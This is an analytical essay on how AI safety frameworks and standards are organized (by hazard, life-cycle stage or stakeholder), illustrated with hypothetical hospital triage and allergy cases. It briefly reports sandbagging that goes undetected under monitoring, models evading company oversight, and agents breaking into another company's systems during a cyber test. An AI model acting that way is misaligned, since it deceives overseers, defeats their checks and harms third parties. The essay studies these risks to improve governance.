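Any list of hazards can be incomplete, and pruning bias suggests that its users will make too little allowance for this, so it matters whether companies look for hazards they haven't listed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance each count for a quarter of the total. The paper scores each company on every criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary) and gives the reasoning for each score.

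| Company | Overall | Risk identification |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 16% |
| Peer ceiling | 54% | 47% |

The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It is 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting each other's practices.

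That wouldn't help with unknown risks. None of the twelve companies committed to a process for finding new kinds of risk. All scored 10% or less on this criterion, and nearly all scored 0%. Amazon and G42 came closest by suggesting that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, might turn up new risks. Nvidia said it might test for "emerging risks". Monitoring for novel risks after release was also rare, and nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on it.

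Companies also seldom explained what they had left out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for this. Cohere did say that it rejected nuclear, radiological and autonomy risks because studies of them are "limited in their methodological maturity". This reason resembles OpenAI's measurability test and has the same weakness. Immature research leaves the size of a risk uncertain, so the risk could as easily be larger than expected as smaller.

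The scores have several limitations, most of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They measure what companies put in writing, and a company may do more or less than it publishes. A badly designed process can earn the same credit as a good one. The researchers work for SaferAI, which helped write G42's framework, and they took their criteria from an earlier paper led by one of them, Siméon Campos. Other raters have ranked the companies differently. For instance, AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas Stelling and colleagues gave the two almost equal scores.

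The scores also predate version 3.1 of Google's framework. In that version, Google promises to review the framework at least once a year. It also says it keeps assessing whether severe risks may arise in other domains, drawing on sources such as internal risk taxonomies and outside research. This is better than nothing, but Google does not describe how it would search for a hazard missing from those sources.

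A more basic problem with using the study as evidence about organizing schemes is that every company did badly. Meta's scenario-based framework scored highest on risk modeling, at 41%, but on unknown risks it was in the same 0–10% range as companies with plain hazard lists. Frameworks organized by hazard do lack a search for new hazards, but their headings can't be the whole explanation if a company that organizes its framework differently has the same gap.

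### Abilities that combine

A list can also fail even when it includes every relevant hazard. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attack has two steps, one that takes laboratory skill and one that takes skill at persuading a supplier to break its rules. Without AI, the attacker has a 10% chance of completing each step, and so a 1% chance of completing both. A company lists both domains and sets each threshold at the point where a model raises the chance of completing that step to 50%.

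| Help from AI | Laboratory step | Supplier step | Both steps | Threshold reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 1% | – |
| A specialist model | 50% | 10% | 5% | Yes |
| An all-round model | 45% | 45% | 20% | No |

The company has to add safeguards to the specialist but can release the all-rounder as it is, even though an attack is four times as likely to succeed with the all-rounder's help as with the specialist's. The company accepts a model when *cᵢ* < *Tᵢ* for every domain *i*, where *cᵢ* is the model's ability in that domain and *Tᵢ* is the threshold. This rule checks each ability separately, but the danger depends on the product of the abilities.

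One remedy is to lower the thresholds. To keep an all-round model down to the specialist's 5%, the company would have to set both at about 22%, since 0.22 × 0.22 is roughly 0.05. But it would then have to restrict a model that gives the attacker a 25% chance at one step and no help with the other, even though the whole attack has only a 2.5% chance of success.

Another remedy is to give the combination its own heading, but the number of pairs grows quickly: *n* domains make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Google's four domains make six pairs. OpenAI has three Tracked Categories and five Research Categories, which it studies without setting thresholds, and these eight categories make 28 pairs.

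None of the 28 pairs has its own heading, though OpenAI discusses one under cybersecurity. A model that was good at hacking and could also carry out long series of actions without human direction might evade the company's monitoring, and so compromise its ability to track every other risk. Two of the Research Categories also add requirements once a model is High in any Tracked Category, but the all-round model in the example does not reach High in any of them.

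One of OpenAI's definitions creates a gap of this kind. The Research Category for autonomous replication and adaptation covers models that can survive, copy themselves and resist shutdown "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories", presumably to avoid counting the same ability twice. A model that spreads with the help of moderate hacking skills falls outside this category because hacking is a tracked ability, but its skills are also too weak to meet the cybersecurity threshold.

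Most of the 28 pairs are probably no more dangerous than their parts, and developers may notice some of those that are. The domains are broader than single skills. OpenAI's biological evaluations, for example, cover five stages of making a weapon, including acquiring the materials, so testers could find a talent for deceiving suppliers if they looked for it. Abilities also tend to improve together, so a model just below two thresholds may soon reach one of them.

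Google has made some progress towards testing for combinations. Its misalignment threshold requires both situational awareness (the ability to discover and use details of how Google has deployed the model) and stealth (the ability to get around basic oversight). In April 2026 Google also put misalignment and machine learning R&D under one heading, though they still have separate thresholds.

The combination argument shows that a list of separate thresholds can let a dangerous model through, but not how often that happens. The companies haven't shown that it is rare. Stelling and colleagues scored none of them above 50% for demonstrating that their thresholds and safeguards keep the remaining risk acceptable.

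### Harms that add up

Harm can accumulate across incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines systemic risk to include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If a model contributed to 300 separate accidents that killed ten people each, 3,000 people would die and no accident would come near the limit. The definition also mentions foreseeable risks of severe harm more generally, so OpenAI could still decide to count these deaths, but the definition gives no figure for when a series of small incidents becomes severe.

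Abilities can also accumulate from one version of a model to the next. If a company compared each version only with the one before it, ten successive 5% gains would compound to 63% without any one looking important. Google avoids this by comparing a new version with the last one that went through a full capability assessment, so a framework based on hazards can deal with accumulation when its writers think of it.

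Risk that accumulates across companies is harder to address. Google reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker ones, but it must acknowledge this publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the overall risk will not meaningfully increase. Each company could be right about its own contribution, but if ten companies reason this way, their small additions may add up to a large risk that nobody has assessed. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

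### Thresholds that outsiders can check

A major argument for hazard lists is that they let outsiders hold a company to its commitments. A recent test of this involves OpenAI, which in April 2025 described what would count as Critical in cybersecurity. One way a model could qualify was by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems, without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model called Astra might meet that description.

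Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it did. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into a working attack. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. It released Astra on September 3, and its *Safety overview* (2026) restated the Critical rating.

The threshold was only part of the reason for the delay. OpenAI also cited an incident in which AI agents running a cybersecurity test had broken into another company's systems, and OpenAI itself judged whether the new safeguards were good enough. Even so, anyone can compare the 2025 definition with the 2026 announcements. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models became Critical, but on August 18, 2026, when Astra may have been at that level, the company was still promising the update.

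Named thresholds also make it easier to see when a company backs away from them. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 did not. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, which xAI released in July, had cyber abilities that exceeded the draft's thresholds. xAI had also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and now said only that it "may" show outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. The researchers found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification, though they treat Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause unilaterally as an explained change.

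The thresholds in the draft did not restrain xAI, but they made it possible to say exactly what the company had given up. Many other thresholds are too vague even for that. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for expressing their thresholds in numbers, and a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" can be read in many ways.

### Longer lists

Companies can also add categories when critics say their lists of hazards are incomplete. OpenAI, for example, has five Research Categories: long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. For each, the company promises to develop its account of the threat, improve ways of measuring it, and publish summaries where feasible.

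These promises are weaker than a threshold, but OpenAI does study the topics they cover. In September 2026 it reported that Astra could underperform on tests without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. This matters for every category in the framework, because a model that hides its abilities could appear to be below any threshold. OpenAI tested for this behavior, known as sandbagging, and published the results even though it is not a Tracked Category. Outsiders can't tell whether the company would have done the same without the Research Categories.

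Google has added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. They are a version of the first remedy for combinations and should catch some all-round models earlier. So far they exist only for CBRN weapons and misalignment, not for cyberattacks or manipulation.

The EU's Code of Practice goes further. Every signatory must assess four named risks and also look for other systemic risks that its models could pose. In principle, this is the best available way to catch unlisted hazards, because it doesn't depend on anyone having listed the right ones in advance. OpenAI describes a "holistic risk assessment process", but arrives at the same four risks the Code names, which head its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Perhaps nothing else qualified, but outsiders can't tell how thorough the search was unless the company publishes which other risks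 it considered and why it rejected them.

OpenAI no longer seems to think a list of hazards is enough. In August 2026, it wrote that it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and would bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. The GPT-6.2 system card of November 17 still rated models under the three Tracked Categories. A day later, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, whose main headings are research, internal deployment and external deployment.

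## Documents organized by stage of the system's life

OpenAI's November document is organized by stages in a model's life, with main headings for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Engineers were already organizing work on software and other complex systems this way, and ISO/IEC have adapted the practice to AI. Stage headings make people ask when a risk arises. They may also encourage people to examine each stage separately and miss a fault that arises in one stage and causes harm in another.

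### Stages, checks and handovers

A life cycle document divides a system's life into stages, lists the work and checks for each, and calls for each team to leave a record for the next. ISO/IEC 22989 names eight stages: inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, re-evaluation, and retirement. *Verification* tests whether a system meets its specification, and *validation* whether it suits its intended use.

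ISO/IEC 5338 describes the work done over a system's life. The first two columns below show which of its processes covers each step in building a machine learning model. The third gives examples of what the developer of the hospital's triage tool might pass on.

| Step | Process in ISO/IEC 5338 | Record for the next team |
|---|---|---|
| Set requirements | System requirements definition | Required accuracy and speed |
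| Acquire and prepare data | AI data engineering | Labeled patient records and the labeling rule |
| Train and tune the model | Implementation; later, maintenance | The model and its settings |
| Test before deployment | Verification | Test results |
| Deploy | Transition | The installed version |
| Test after deployment | Continuous validation | Reports of falling accuracy, which go back to the data team |

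ISO/IEC note that a stage can have entry and exit criteria based on the system's requirements. ISO/IEC don't set the thresholds for these criteria, so the developer has to decide, for example, whether 98% accuracy is good enough.

None of the ISO/IEC standards is organized purely by stage. A process in 5338 can occur in several stages, and ISO/IEC do not prescribe any particular life cycle. ISO/IEC 23894, on risk management for AI, follows the clause order of ISO 31000 and leaves the life cycle to an annex, which gives an example of how risk management could map onto the stages in 22989. According to its main text, however, the stages that fall within a project directly affect the scope, context and criteria of that project's risk management. A contractor whose project is to label data could therefore follow the guidance carefully and never consider what happens on the ward.

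The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI system lifecycle*, part of an Australian government standard, is a purer example. The agency arranges the document's statements and criteria under three stages (discover, operate and retire), so the criticisms of stage schemes apply to it most directly.

The ISO/IEC standards are all still in their first editions. ISO/IEC published 23894 in February 2023 and 5338 in December 2023. The 2022 vocabulary standard, 22989, is still current, but ISO/IEC have drafted an amendment on generative AI, with a European publication date of March 2027, and began work on a second amendment in October 2025. The delay matters because most AI risk management standards predate frontier AI and were designed for narrow systems, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out.

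### The argument for neglect

The case against stage schemes goes like this:

1. People check each stage against that stage's own criteria.
2. A fault can meet those criteria and still cause harm in a later stage.
3. Nobody owns the path between the two stages.
4. So people who work under a stage scheme miss cross-stage risks.

ISO/IEC 5338 itself gives the third premise some support. ISO/IEC expect that separate organizations may own different stages, so they describe the processes in a way that minimizes dependencies between them and lets one organization or several carry them out. This is sensible when the company that labels the data may never deal with the hospital that buys the tool. But minimizing dependencies in the description doesn't remove them from the system. ISO/IEC seem aware of this danger, since they also warn that dividing work into stages does not imply complete separation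 in time or within the organization.

Even if all three premises are true, they don't establish systematic neglect without a comparison with another scheme. Paths without an owner come from dividing work among teams and companies, and would exist whatever headings the safety document used. None of the inspection experiments divided the work by stage, so they don't provide this comparison.

### A labeling rule that passes its check

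Suppose the developer of the triage tool needs to label each patient in a large archive of records "urgent" or "not urgent", and writes a rule that relies heavily on a fast pulse. Many heart patients take beta blockers, which slow the heart, so a seriously ill patient on these drugs may not have a fast pulse.

Doctors review a random 10,000 of the labels and disagree with 200. The rule passes because its 98% accuracy meets the pass mark. Nobody sorts the errors by medication, which would show that all 200 were for the 400 patients on beta blockers.

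The model then learns the rule perfectly. At verification, testers compare its answers with labels held back from training, and it scores 100% because the same rule produced those labels. Deployment also goes smoothly, but one buyer is a heart hospital, where 40% of patients take beta blockers.

| | Records used for labeling check | Heart hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients on beta blockers | 4% | 40% |
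| Error rate among them | 50% | 50% |
| Error rate among everyone else | 0% | 0% |
| Overall error rate | 2% | 20% |

The rule has not changed, and nobody has failed a check, but the tool is now wrong ten times as often.

More generally, let *ε* be the overall error rate at the check, *q₀* the group's share of the records and *q₁* its larger share after release. The group can't have more errors than there are in total, so its own error rate is at most *ε*/*q₀* (or 100%, if that is lower). The overall error rate after release can therefore reach

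*q₁* × *ε*/*q₀* = 0.40 × 0.02/0.04 = 20%.

The example is the worst case that a 98% pass mark allows for a group of this size. If the errors had been spread evenly across patients, the tool would have been 98% accurate at the heart hospital as well.

This risk is cross-stage but not emergent, because anyone who pulled out the 400 records would have seen that half the labels were wrong. But the data team had no particular reason to pull them out, because when it checked the labels, it did not know that a heart hospital would buy the tool. This problem is much worse for developers of general-purpose models, who cannot list everyone who will use the model or what they will use it for.

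In a scheme organized by hazard, a heading such as "worse results for some groups" might have prompted the data team to sort the errors by patient group, if whoever wrote the list had thought to include it. The team would still have had to choose medication from the many ways of grouping patients. The stage scheme therefore has a disadvantage in this example, but a smaller one than it first appears.

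### Use inside the developer before release

The eight stages have no obvious place for a model that its developer uses before releasing it. Suppose an AI company lets an unreleased model write code for the company's own systems while still testing it. The model is in verification, because nobody has approved it for release, and also in operation, because it is doing real work. Any safeguard the company postpones until deployment will come too late to prevent harm the model does before then.

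ISO/IEC 23894 advises organizations to consider internal use and to keep an inventory of where they develop or use AI. But the advice on internal use is one sentence in a table of general principles, far from the annex on the life cycle, so a reader who worked through only the life cycle stages would miss it.

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on September 29, 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), can be read as an attempt to add the missing stage. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This definition excludes internal use, so legislators had to write separate duties for it. The duties in the table apply to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

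| | Release to third parties | Internal use |
|---|---|---|
| When the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards | As part of the decision to deploy | As part of the decision to use the model "extensively" |
| What it reports | A transparency report, with summaries of its risk assessments | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| When it reports | At or before release | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses |
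| Who sees the report | The public, with some redactions | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |

In its published framework, the developer must also describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. This is a considerable improvement on having no checkpoint, because a company now owes an account of a model's dangers before release.

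The checkpoint is weaker than the one at release, though. The law doesn't define "extensively", so the developer largely decides when the stage begins. Enforcers also have too little information. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that compliance will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's Attorney General. Media reports are likely to help least with internal use, because journalists can't test a model that only employees can reach. Confidentiality has legitimate purposes, such as protecting trade secrets and security, but it makes enforcement depend mostly on whistleblowers.

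Adding a stage also doesn't address risks that pass from one stage to another. Suppose the unreleased model writes a subtle flaw into software that the company later sells. The review of internal use might find no catastrophic risk, and the review of the product might focus on the product's own model. Eight stages make 28 pairs of an earlier stage and a later one, and a ninth stage adds eight more. SB 53 gives internal use the heading it needed, but someone still has to track what internal use produces into later stages.

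A safety document can include a checkpoint before internal use without being organized by stage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is organized by hazard, but it already required protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use of some models.

### Deployment that feeds back into training

Some AI systems keep training incrementally while in operation, which ISO/IEC 22989 calls *continuous learning*. The version in use is then no longer the one that passed verification.

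Life cycle standards handle this better than one might expect. ISO/IEC 22989 includes continuous validation as a stage for systems with continuous learning. ISO/IEC 5338, published the following year, extends it to all AI systems, because even an unchanged model can become less accurate when its inputs change (*data drift*) or when the desired output changes (*concept drift*). The feedback loop therefore has a heading in the life cycle, and someone is responsible for testing the system after release.

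Deciding what to test the triage tool against is harder. Suppose nurses at the heart hospital correct one in ten of the tool's mistakes and accept all its other answers. The tool is wrong for 20% of patients, so the nurses overrule it for only 2%. If the developer uses their decisions as the right answers, it will measure the tool's accuracy as 98%, the same as the labeling rule's original score, but the true figure is 80%. If the developer then retrains the tool on the nurses' decisions, 18% of the new labels will be wrong.

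To escape the loop, the developer needs judgments that the tool hasn't influenced, for example from doctors who assess a sample of patients without seeing its answers. People can see from a heading for continuous validation that they should test, but not that the nurses' decisions are no longer independent of the tool. To discover that, they would have to trace how the nurses reached those decisions. In this case the stage scheme leads people to look in the right place, and the remaining difficulty is mostly one of skill.

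### Retirement and replacement

ISO/IEC standards define a life cycle as running from conception through retirement but say little about its end. In ISO/IEC 22989, retirement shares a page with two other stages and the start of the next clause. In ISO/IEC 5338, the disposal process takes up at most a page, compared with about three for data engineering. Page counts are crude evidence, since switching a system off may need less explanation than building a dataset.

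A more serious problem is that a system's life cycle ends at retirement, while the organization that used it carries on. Suppose the hospital replaces its triage tool. The old tool scored patients from 1 to 5, with 1 the most urgent, and the software that assigns beds reads those scores. The new tool uses 5 for the most urgent. Even if the new tool's developer tested it thoroughly and the old tool's developer shut it down correctly, the software will put the sickest patients last in the queue for beds. Neither tool's life-cycle diagram has a stage for this fault, because it arises in the switch from one tool to the other.

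ISO/IEC 23894 comes close to this problem. It suggests that when an AI system replaces an existing one, the organization can assess which risks the change reduces and which it transfers. A separate table, on the organization's internal context, mentions that staff may lose expertise as AI supports more of their decisions. A careful reader could connect these points and ask whether the nurses can still judge urgency on the day between the old tool and the new one. But the standard does not make that connection, and the assessment is optional.

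The labeling error can also remain after the tool is retired. If the new developer trains its model on the hospital's past triage decisions, the model inherits many of the old tool's mistakes about patients on beta blockers. An error from the data stage of one system then causes harm in the operation of another, perhaps years later and at a different company. ISO/IEC 8183 helps somewhat because it has separate stages for decommissioning the data and decommissioning the system. A hospital that followed it would have an occasion to ask who may reuse the records, even if it had already switched off the tool.

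### Whether traceability closes the gap

A fair objection to the argument for neglect is that the life cycle is not a one-way production line. ISO/IEC 5338 allows the sequence to run backwards, for example from verification to design, and has developers repeat development and deployment when they fix bugs or update the system. A team monitoring the heart hospital for data drift could notice the jump from 4% to 40% and send the tool back. But monitoring usually catches a fault only after patients have been exposed to it, and the team would notice the jump only if it was recording medication.

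Another defense of organizing by stage is that it is the only one of the four schemes that makes people ask *when* a risk arises. A heading such as "cyber" does not prompt anyone to consider whether the danger enters with the training data or after the system has been retired. A scenario puts events in order, but it starts wherever its writer chose. Stage headings make people think about even dull periods such as retirement. This is an advantage, although other documents can ask when risks arise without being organized by stage. The draft European standard *AI Risk Management*, for instance, has providers identify hazards and apply the same process throughout the life cycle. Medical software standards such as IEC 62304 and some safety cases for machine learning combine stages with other headings.

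The most direct answer to the third premise is *traceability*, the ability to follow a dataset, component or decision forward to everything that depends on it and back to its origin. ISO/IEC 5338 includes processes for this, in which developers manage datasets and data preparation scripts as parts of the system, record where data came from and what happened to it, and document their experiments.

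In the triage example, once a doctor had noticed the errors, the developer could use these records to trace them to the labeling rule, find every other model trained on the same labels, and warn the hospitals using those models. Before anyone noticed the errors, the records would have gone unread. They would have shown that the rule produced the labels and that the labels passed at 98%, neither of which looks alarming.

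A better handover could have warned the heart hospital in advance. Suppose the developer had told each buyer that the labels were 98% accurate and that 4% of the patients in the reviewed sample took beta blockers. The hospital could have put its own 40% into the formula and found that the error rate might be as high as 20%, even without knowing that the rule was faulty. If the hospital could tolerate an error rate of 5%, the same formula gives a limit of 10% on the share of patients taking beta blockers. Above that limit, someone should test the tool again before using it. This method works only for groups the developer thought to count, such as patients taking a particular medication.

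Traceability alone therefore records the gap but doesn't close it. To close it, the record has to include the conditions under which the check was valid, and someone at the receiving end needs a duty to compare them with the new setting and the authority to stop the deployment. That duty could fall to the developer or the buyer. ISO/IEC 23894 partly meets this need by advising top management to identify individuals with the authority to address AI risks and the responsibility for monitoring them, but it can't guarantee that those people will have the necessary information. It acknowledges that contracts, intellectual property and market restrictions can limit how far a developer can track its customers' use of a system, and it recommends capturing such restrictions in the risk management process. A developer could follow that advice, record that it can't see which patients its customers treat,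 and still give the heart hospital no warning.

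## Documents organized by the people and organizations involved

Some safety documents are organized by who must act, and others by who may be harmed. People call both "stakeholder" schemes. A document organized by who must act has headings for the developer and the heart hospital, with duties under each, and is designed to settle questions such as which of them should have compared the share of patients on beta blockers. It has no heading for patients, because they have no duties. A document organized by who may be harmed has a heading for patients, with harms under it, but may not mention the company that supplied the model.

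### Duties by role in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its heaviest obligations on "high-risk" AI systems. These are mainly systems for use in eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice, and products or safety components of products that EU safety law already covers. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) distinguishes three roles in the Act. The third is the deployer, whose duties are set out in Article 26, which the AI Act Service Desk reproduces on its *Article 26* page.

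| Role | Main duties | What it writes down |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider, which develops a general-purpose model | Assess and reduce systemic risks, if the model is among the most capable; inform companies that build on it | Risk assessments; information for those companies |
| System provider, which sells a high-risk application under its own name | Manage risks continuously; make the system accurate and robust | Instructions for use, including the system's accuracy; technical documentation |
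| Deployer, which uses the application in its work | Follow the instructions; assign competent people to oversee the system; monitor it, and stop using it if it seems dangerous | Logs, kept for at least six months; reports of serious incidents |

The duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. There is no record yet of what companies missed, so criticism of the duties is based on the text of the law.

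Dividing a document by role directly addresses risks that no one is responsible for. Gardhouse and colleagues note that American software providers have sometimes pushed risk management onto end users, who had little practical control over the product. That is harder to do when the law names the responsible party. The division can also assign a duty to whoever can most easily carry it out. For example, the developer of a model can stop it from reproducing sensitive training data more reliably than a hundred application builders can.

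Real supply chains don't always fit three roles, though. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) has four roles because it separates companies that fine-tune a model from those that integrate it into a product.

### Lists of affected people

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for the policies and processes an organization uses to manage its AI work. Clause 4.2 requires the organization to determine which *interested parties* are relevant, what they require, and which of those requirements it will address (ISO/IEC, 2023). An interested party is any person or organization that can affect a decision or activity, be affected by it, or "perceive itself to be affected" by it. A patient, a shareholder and a regulator would all qualify.

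This is a weak prompt for finding harms. The organization must document the scope of its management system, but clause 4.2 does not require it to document the list of parties. It could name patients as an interested party, decide not to address one of their requirements, and still satisfy the clause. ISO/IEC define a requirement as a need or expectation that is stated, obligatory or implied by common practice. Patients may have needs that fall outside this definition because nobody has noticed them yet.

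ISO/IEC 42005 (ISO/IEC, 2025), which gives guidance on impact assessment, calls for more information. An organization that follows it describes the system, its data and the environment it will work in. The organization then lists the people directly affected and other interested parties, the benefits and harms, the possible failures and misuses, and the measures it will take. An analyst who works through these headings has to write something about patients.

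The AI Act contains a list of this kind too. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 27*, public bodies and some private companies must identify the groups that a high-risk system is likely to affect and the specific risks to each. This duty covers only systems in the areas the Act lists, so a system that is high-risk solely because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, is exempt.

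### An allergy lost between three organizations

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that reads a new patient's clinical notes and fills in a one-page admission form. The tool is high-risk because it is a medical device. A builder of medical applications sells it, and it runs on another company's general-purpose model.

The model's developer designed it to leave a topic out of a summary when the source text doesn't mention it, so that it doesn't guess. Doctors dislike blank boxes, so when the summary contains no allergies, the builder's form shows "No known allergies". This was correct in all the builder's tests, because the test hospitals kept allergies in the clinical notes. This hospital keeps them in a pharmacy database and sends the tool the clinical notes, as instructed. A trained doctor checks the form against the notes, also as instructed, finds no discrepancy, and gives penicillin to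 a patient who is allergic to it.

| Party | What it did | What would have prevented the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Told the builder that the model omits topics it finds nothing about | Having the model write "no information about allergies" |
| Application builder | Tested the tool, stated its accuracy and wrote instructions | Showing "No allergies in the notes supplied" |
| Hospital | Followed the instructions and had a trained doctor check the form | Sending the pharmacy records too |

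Any of the three could have prevented the accident, and each had some reason to think its own part was in order. A strict regulator might still say that the builder failed in its duty to manage risks, because it assumed that missing information meant nothing was wrong. That view is reasonable, and reading the duty so broadly would close much of the gap between roles. But it would also make the builder responsible for anticipating how every hospital keeps its records.

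Several documents could have mentioned the link between the blank and the database. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* requires the system provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information the provider needs. The developer and builder could note in their agreement that the model omits topics it finds nothing about, but the builder already knew that. The builder didn't know about the pharmacy database, and Article 26 does not require a hospital to describe its record-keeping to the builder before using a tool. Article 27 requires some deployers to describe the processes in which they will use a system, but they send the results to a regulator, and this tool is exempt.

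That leaves the instructions for use, which the builder writes and the hospital reads. The single sentence "The form shows only allergies recorded in the notes you supply" would have been enough.

An impact assessment might have led someone to write that sentence. An assessor who saw "patients" on the list and "wrong treatment" among the harms could well ask what happens to a patient whose allergy is missing from the form. Hospital staff carrying out the assessment would know about the pharmacy database, but the builder's staff could ask the same question and still not know the answer. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 advises organizations to consider a single assessment when a system consists of several interconnected AI systems. That advice would not cover the pharmacy database, which is ordinary software, though the heading on the system's environment might.

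### When every party meets its own duty

Philosophers and lawyers call this the *many-hands problem*. Several parties contribute to a harm, and none has full knowledge of it, control over it or responsibility for it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that users understand best how they will use a system, but may not know about failures that companies further up the chain have already identified.

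Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make the problem worse. An agent might use a search engine, a payment service and a calendar, and the companies that run these tools are often neither model providers nor system providers under the Act. Their contribution to the risk depends mainly on what they promise in contracts.

Those contracts may never exist, because a system provider can't sign an agreement with a supplier it can't identify, as Schnurr (2026) points out in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*. If an agent connects to a web service only at runtime, the company behind the service may also be unaware that its service has become part of a high-risk system.

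Schnurr recommends passing information along the chain, with each company dealing only with its direct suppliers. This would need far fewer contracts and would use what each company knows about its own suppliers. However, a warning could stop at any company in the chain. If each of three companies passes on a relevant warning nine times in ten, it reaches the end 73% of the time. The actual rate could be much lower, because a supplier that has no experience with hospitals may not recognize which facts matter there.

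Schnurr would also limit these duties to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, so that rules for such systems don't spread to every digital service. Companies that would benefit from this limit, including Microsoft and Apple, supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared. The concern is still real, because a search engine can't reasonably investigate every program that sends it a query.

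The EU strengthened one part of the chain in July 2026. If a company repurposes an AI system in a way that makes it high-risk, the original provider must now tell the company about "known limitations and failure modes". The provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system must not be made high-risk. The duty would also do little in a case like the allergy. The model did not fail by omitting topics that the notes don't mention, so its developer would have had no reason to list that behavior.

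As with stage headings, none of this shows that the role headings caused anyone to miss a harm, and the AI Act can't provide a comparison with another scheme while its high-risk duties are on hold. One remedy that Gardhouse and colleagues suggest is that the EU's AI Office could pool the information it already collects from different parties. This would help whether or not the headings caused any harm to be missed, because at least one body would have a view of the whole chain.

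### Who and what the list leaves out

The people who write a list of affected parties usually work for the organization that makes or uses the system. The final draft of 42005 suggests consulting staff in research, marketing, sales, security, operations and legal departments, as well as labor representatives and "other relevant interested parties". Patients could be included in the last group, but only if somebody thought to invite them. Deployers must inform workers before using a high-risk system at work, and in many cases they must also inform the people it helps make decisions about. But informing people does not give them a chance to point out risks.

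A list can also include the right groups but miss the people who belong to two of them. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) examines Article 27 with this problem, called intersectionality, in mind. Suppose a tool is wrong for 30% of patients who are both elderly and not fluent in the hospital's language, and for 1% of everyone else. If one in ten patients in each group also belongs to the other, an assessor who checked the groups separately would find an error rate of about 4% in each (0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 1%), far below the 30% for patients who belong to both.

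A list of the people involved can't yet include everyone at risk. If the next version of a tool is trained on this year's decisions, its mistakes will affect patients who are not yet ill. ISO/IEC's draft advises reassessing when the interested parties or the working environment change, but this helps only after someone notices the change.

Harms to institutions and markets are even harder to place, because they may not belong to any one party. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on these harms. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The paper examines whether the companies responsible for 1,901 incidents in which AI caused harm had disclosed that type of risk, either before the incident or in their next filing. Language models did most of the coding, and agreed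 closely with a human on a sample.

Companies never disclosed the type of risk involved in 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organizations, 53% of those that harmed groups, and 78% of those that harmed society. The figure was 98% for what the researchers call social system harms, such as damage to the news media or concentration of power. In one of these incidents, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet did not mention that type of harm in its filings before or after the incident.

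The 98% depends heavily on how finely the researchers divided the risks.

| Headings used to match incidents to filings | System failures never disclosed | Social system harms never disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 24 risk types | 33% | 98% |
| 7 broad domains | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm at all | 20% | 33% |

Allmendinger and colleagues prefer the 24 types to the broad domains because, under the domains, a warning about inaccurate chatbots would count as disclosing harm to the news media. Their reasoning seems right, and social system harms do worse in every row. Still, a reader who saw only the 98% figure would not know how much of it came from the choice of headings.

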